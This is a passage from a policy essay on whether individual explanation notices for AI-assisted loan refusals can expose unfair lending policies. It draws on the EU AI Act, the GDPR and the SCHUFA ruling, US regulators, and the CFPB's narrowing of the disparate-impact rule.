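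The lending agent would probably fall outside the Act altogether, since the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Suppose instead that the bank trains a network that happens to follow the same policy, and that a loan officer makes the final decision. Once Article 86 takes practical effect, the neighbour's notice might read:

> Our AI system assessed your application and recommended refusal. A loan officer reviewed the recommendation and made the final decision. The main elements were your past default and your lack of a guarantor.

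He may wrongly conclude that he would need both a clean record and a guarantor. He may also assume that the officer weighed his case independently. If she accepts nearly every recommendation, the description of her role is accurate but misleading. In that case, the court's reasoning about SCHUFA suggests that he may have rights under the GDPR after all.

### Explaining to the person affected and to an auditor

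A bank could send accurate notices to everyone it refuses and still have an unfair policy. Suppose that, among people with a past default, 60 per cent have a guarantor in one community and 10 per cent in another. In each community, half of these people have no debt, whether or not they have a guarantor. The agent then approves 30 per cent of people with a past default in the first community and 5 per cent in the second. Each person it refuses may receive a letter that accurately cites a past default, but none of them could discover the gap in approval rates from that letter.

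Pooling the letters would not help much either. Audits based on other people's explanations require a great many of them, and US lenders do not have to explain their decisions to applicants they approve. The guarantor route could therefore be missing from every letter.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a US Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. An applicant could not learn this from a notice that cites "employment history". According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the campaign group Better Markets accuses the OCC, another federal bank regulator, of ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

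Defenders of individual notices can reply that a notice is meant to help someone contest or correct one decision. The CJEU said the main purpose of the GDPR right is to enable people to express their point of view and challenge the decision. The neighbour might learn from his letter that the bank has confused him with someone of the same name. To correct that, he needs to know which facts about him the agent used, not how it treats other communities.

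An auditor needs the decisions on many applicants, information about the groups they belong to and, ideally, a way to submit made-up applications. Regulators can demand much of this. Under the GDPR, they can obtain all the information they need for their work, including material that a company would refuse to show a customer. PYMNTS reports that in the US, the OCC is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI.

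The defenders seem right that one letter can't serve both purposes. But the US notice can fail even at its own purpose, because it doesn't have to tell the neighbour that a guarantor would get him the loan. Contesting a decision can also require some auditing. CK had good reason to doubt that the agency's explanation matched the assessment that led to her refusal, and the court's expert thought that checking it would require other people's scores. Under the CJEU's ruling, she may need a regulator or judge to examine those scores for her.

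Leaving unfair policies to auditors also works only if the law lets them act on what they find. Regulation B used to prohibit lending policies that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB removed this prohibition effective 21 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026), though it is unclear whether courts will accept the change. Two organisations sued over the new rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Unless they succeed, an examiner who finds a gap like the one between the two communities will have less basis for challenging it under Regulation B, although the bank must still give each person it refuses an accurate reason.
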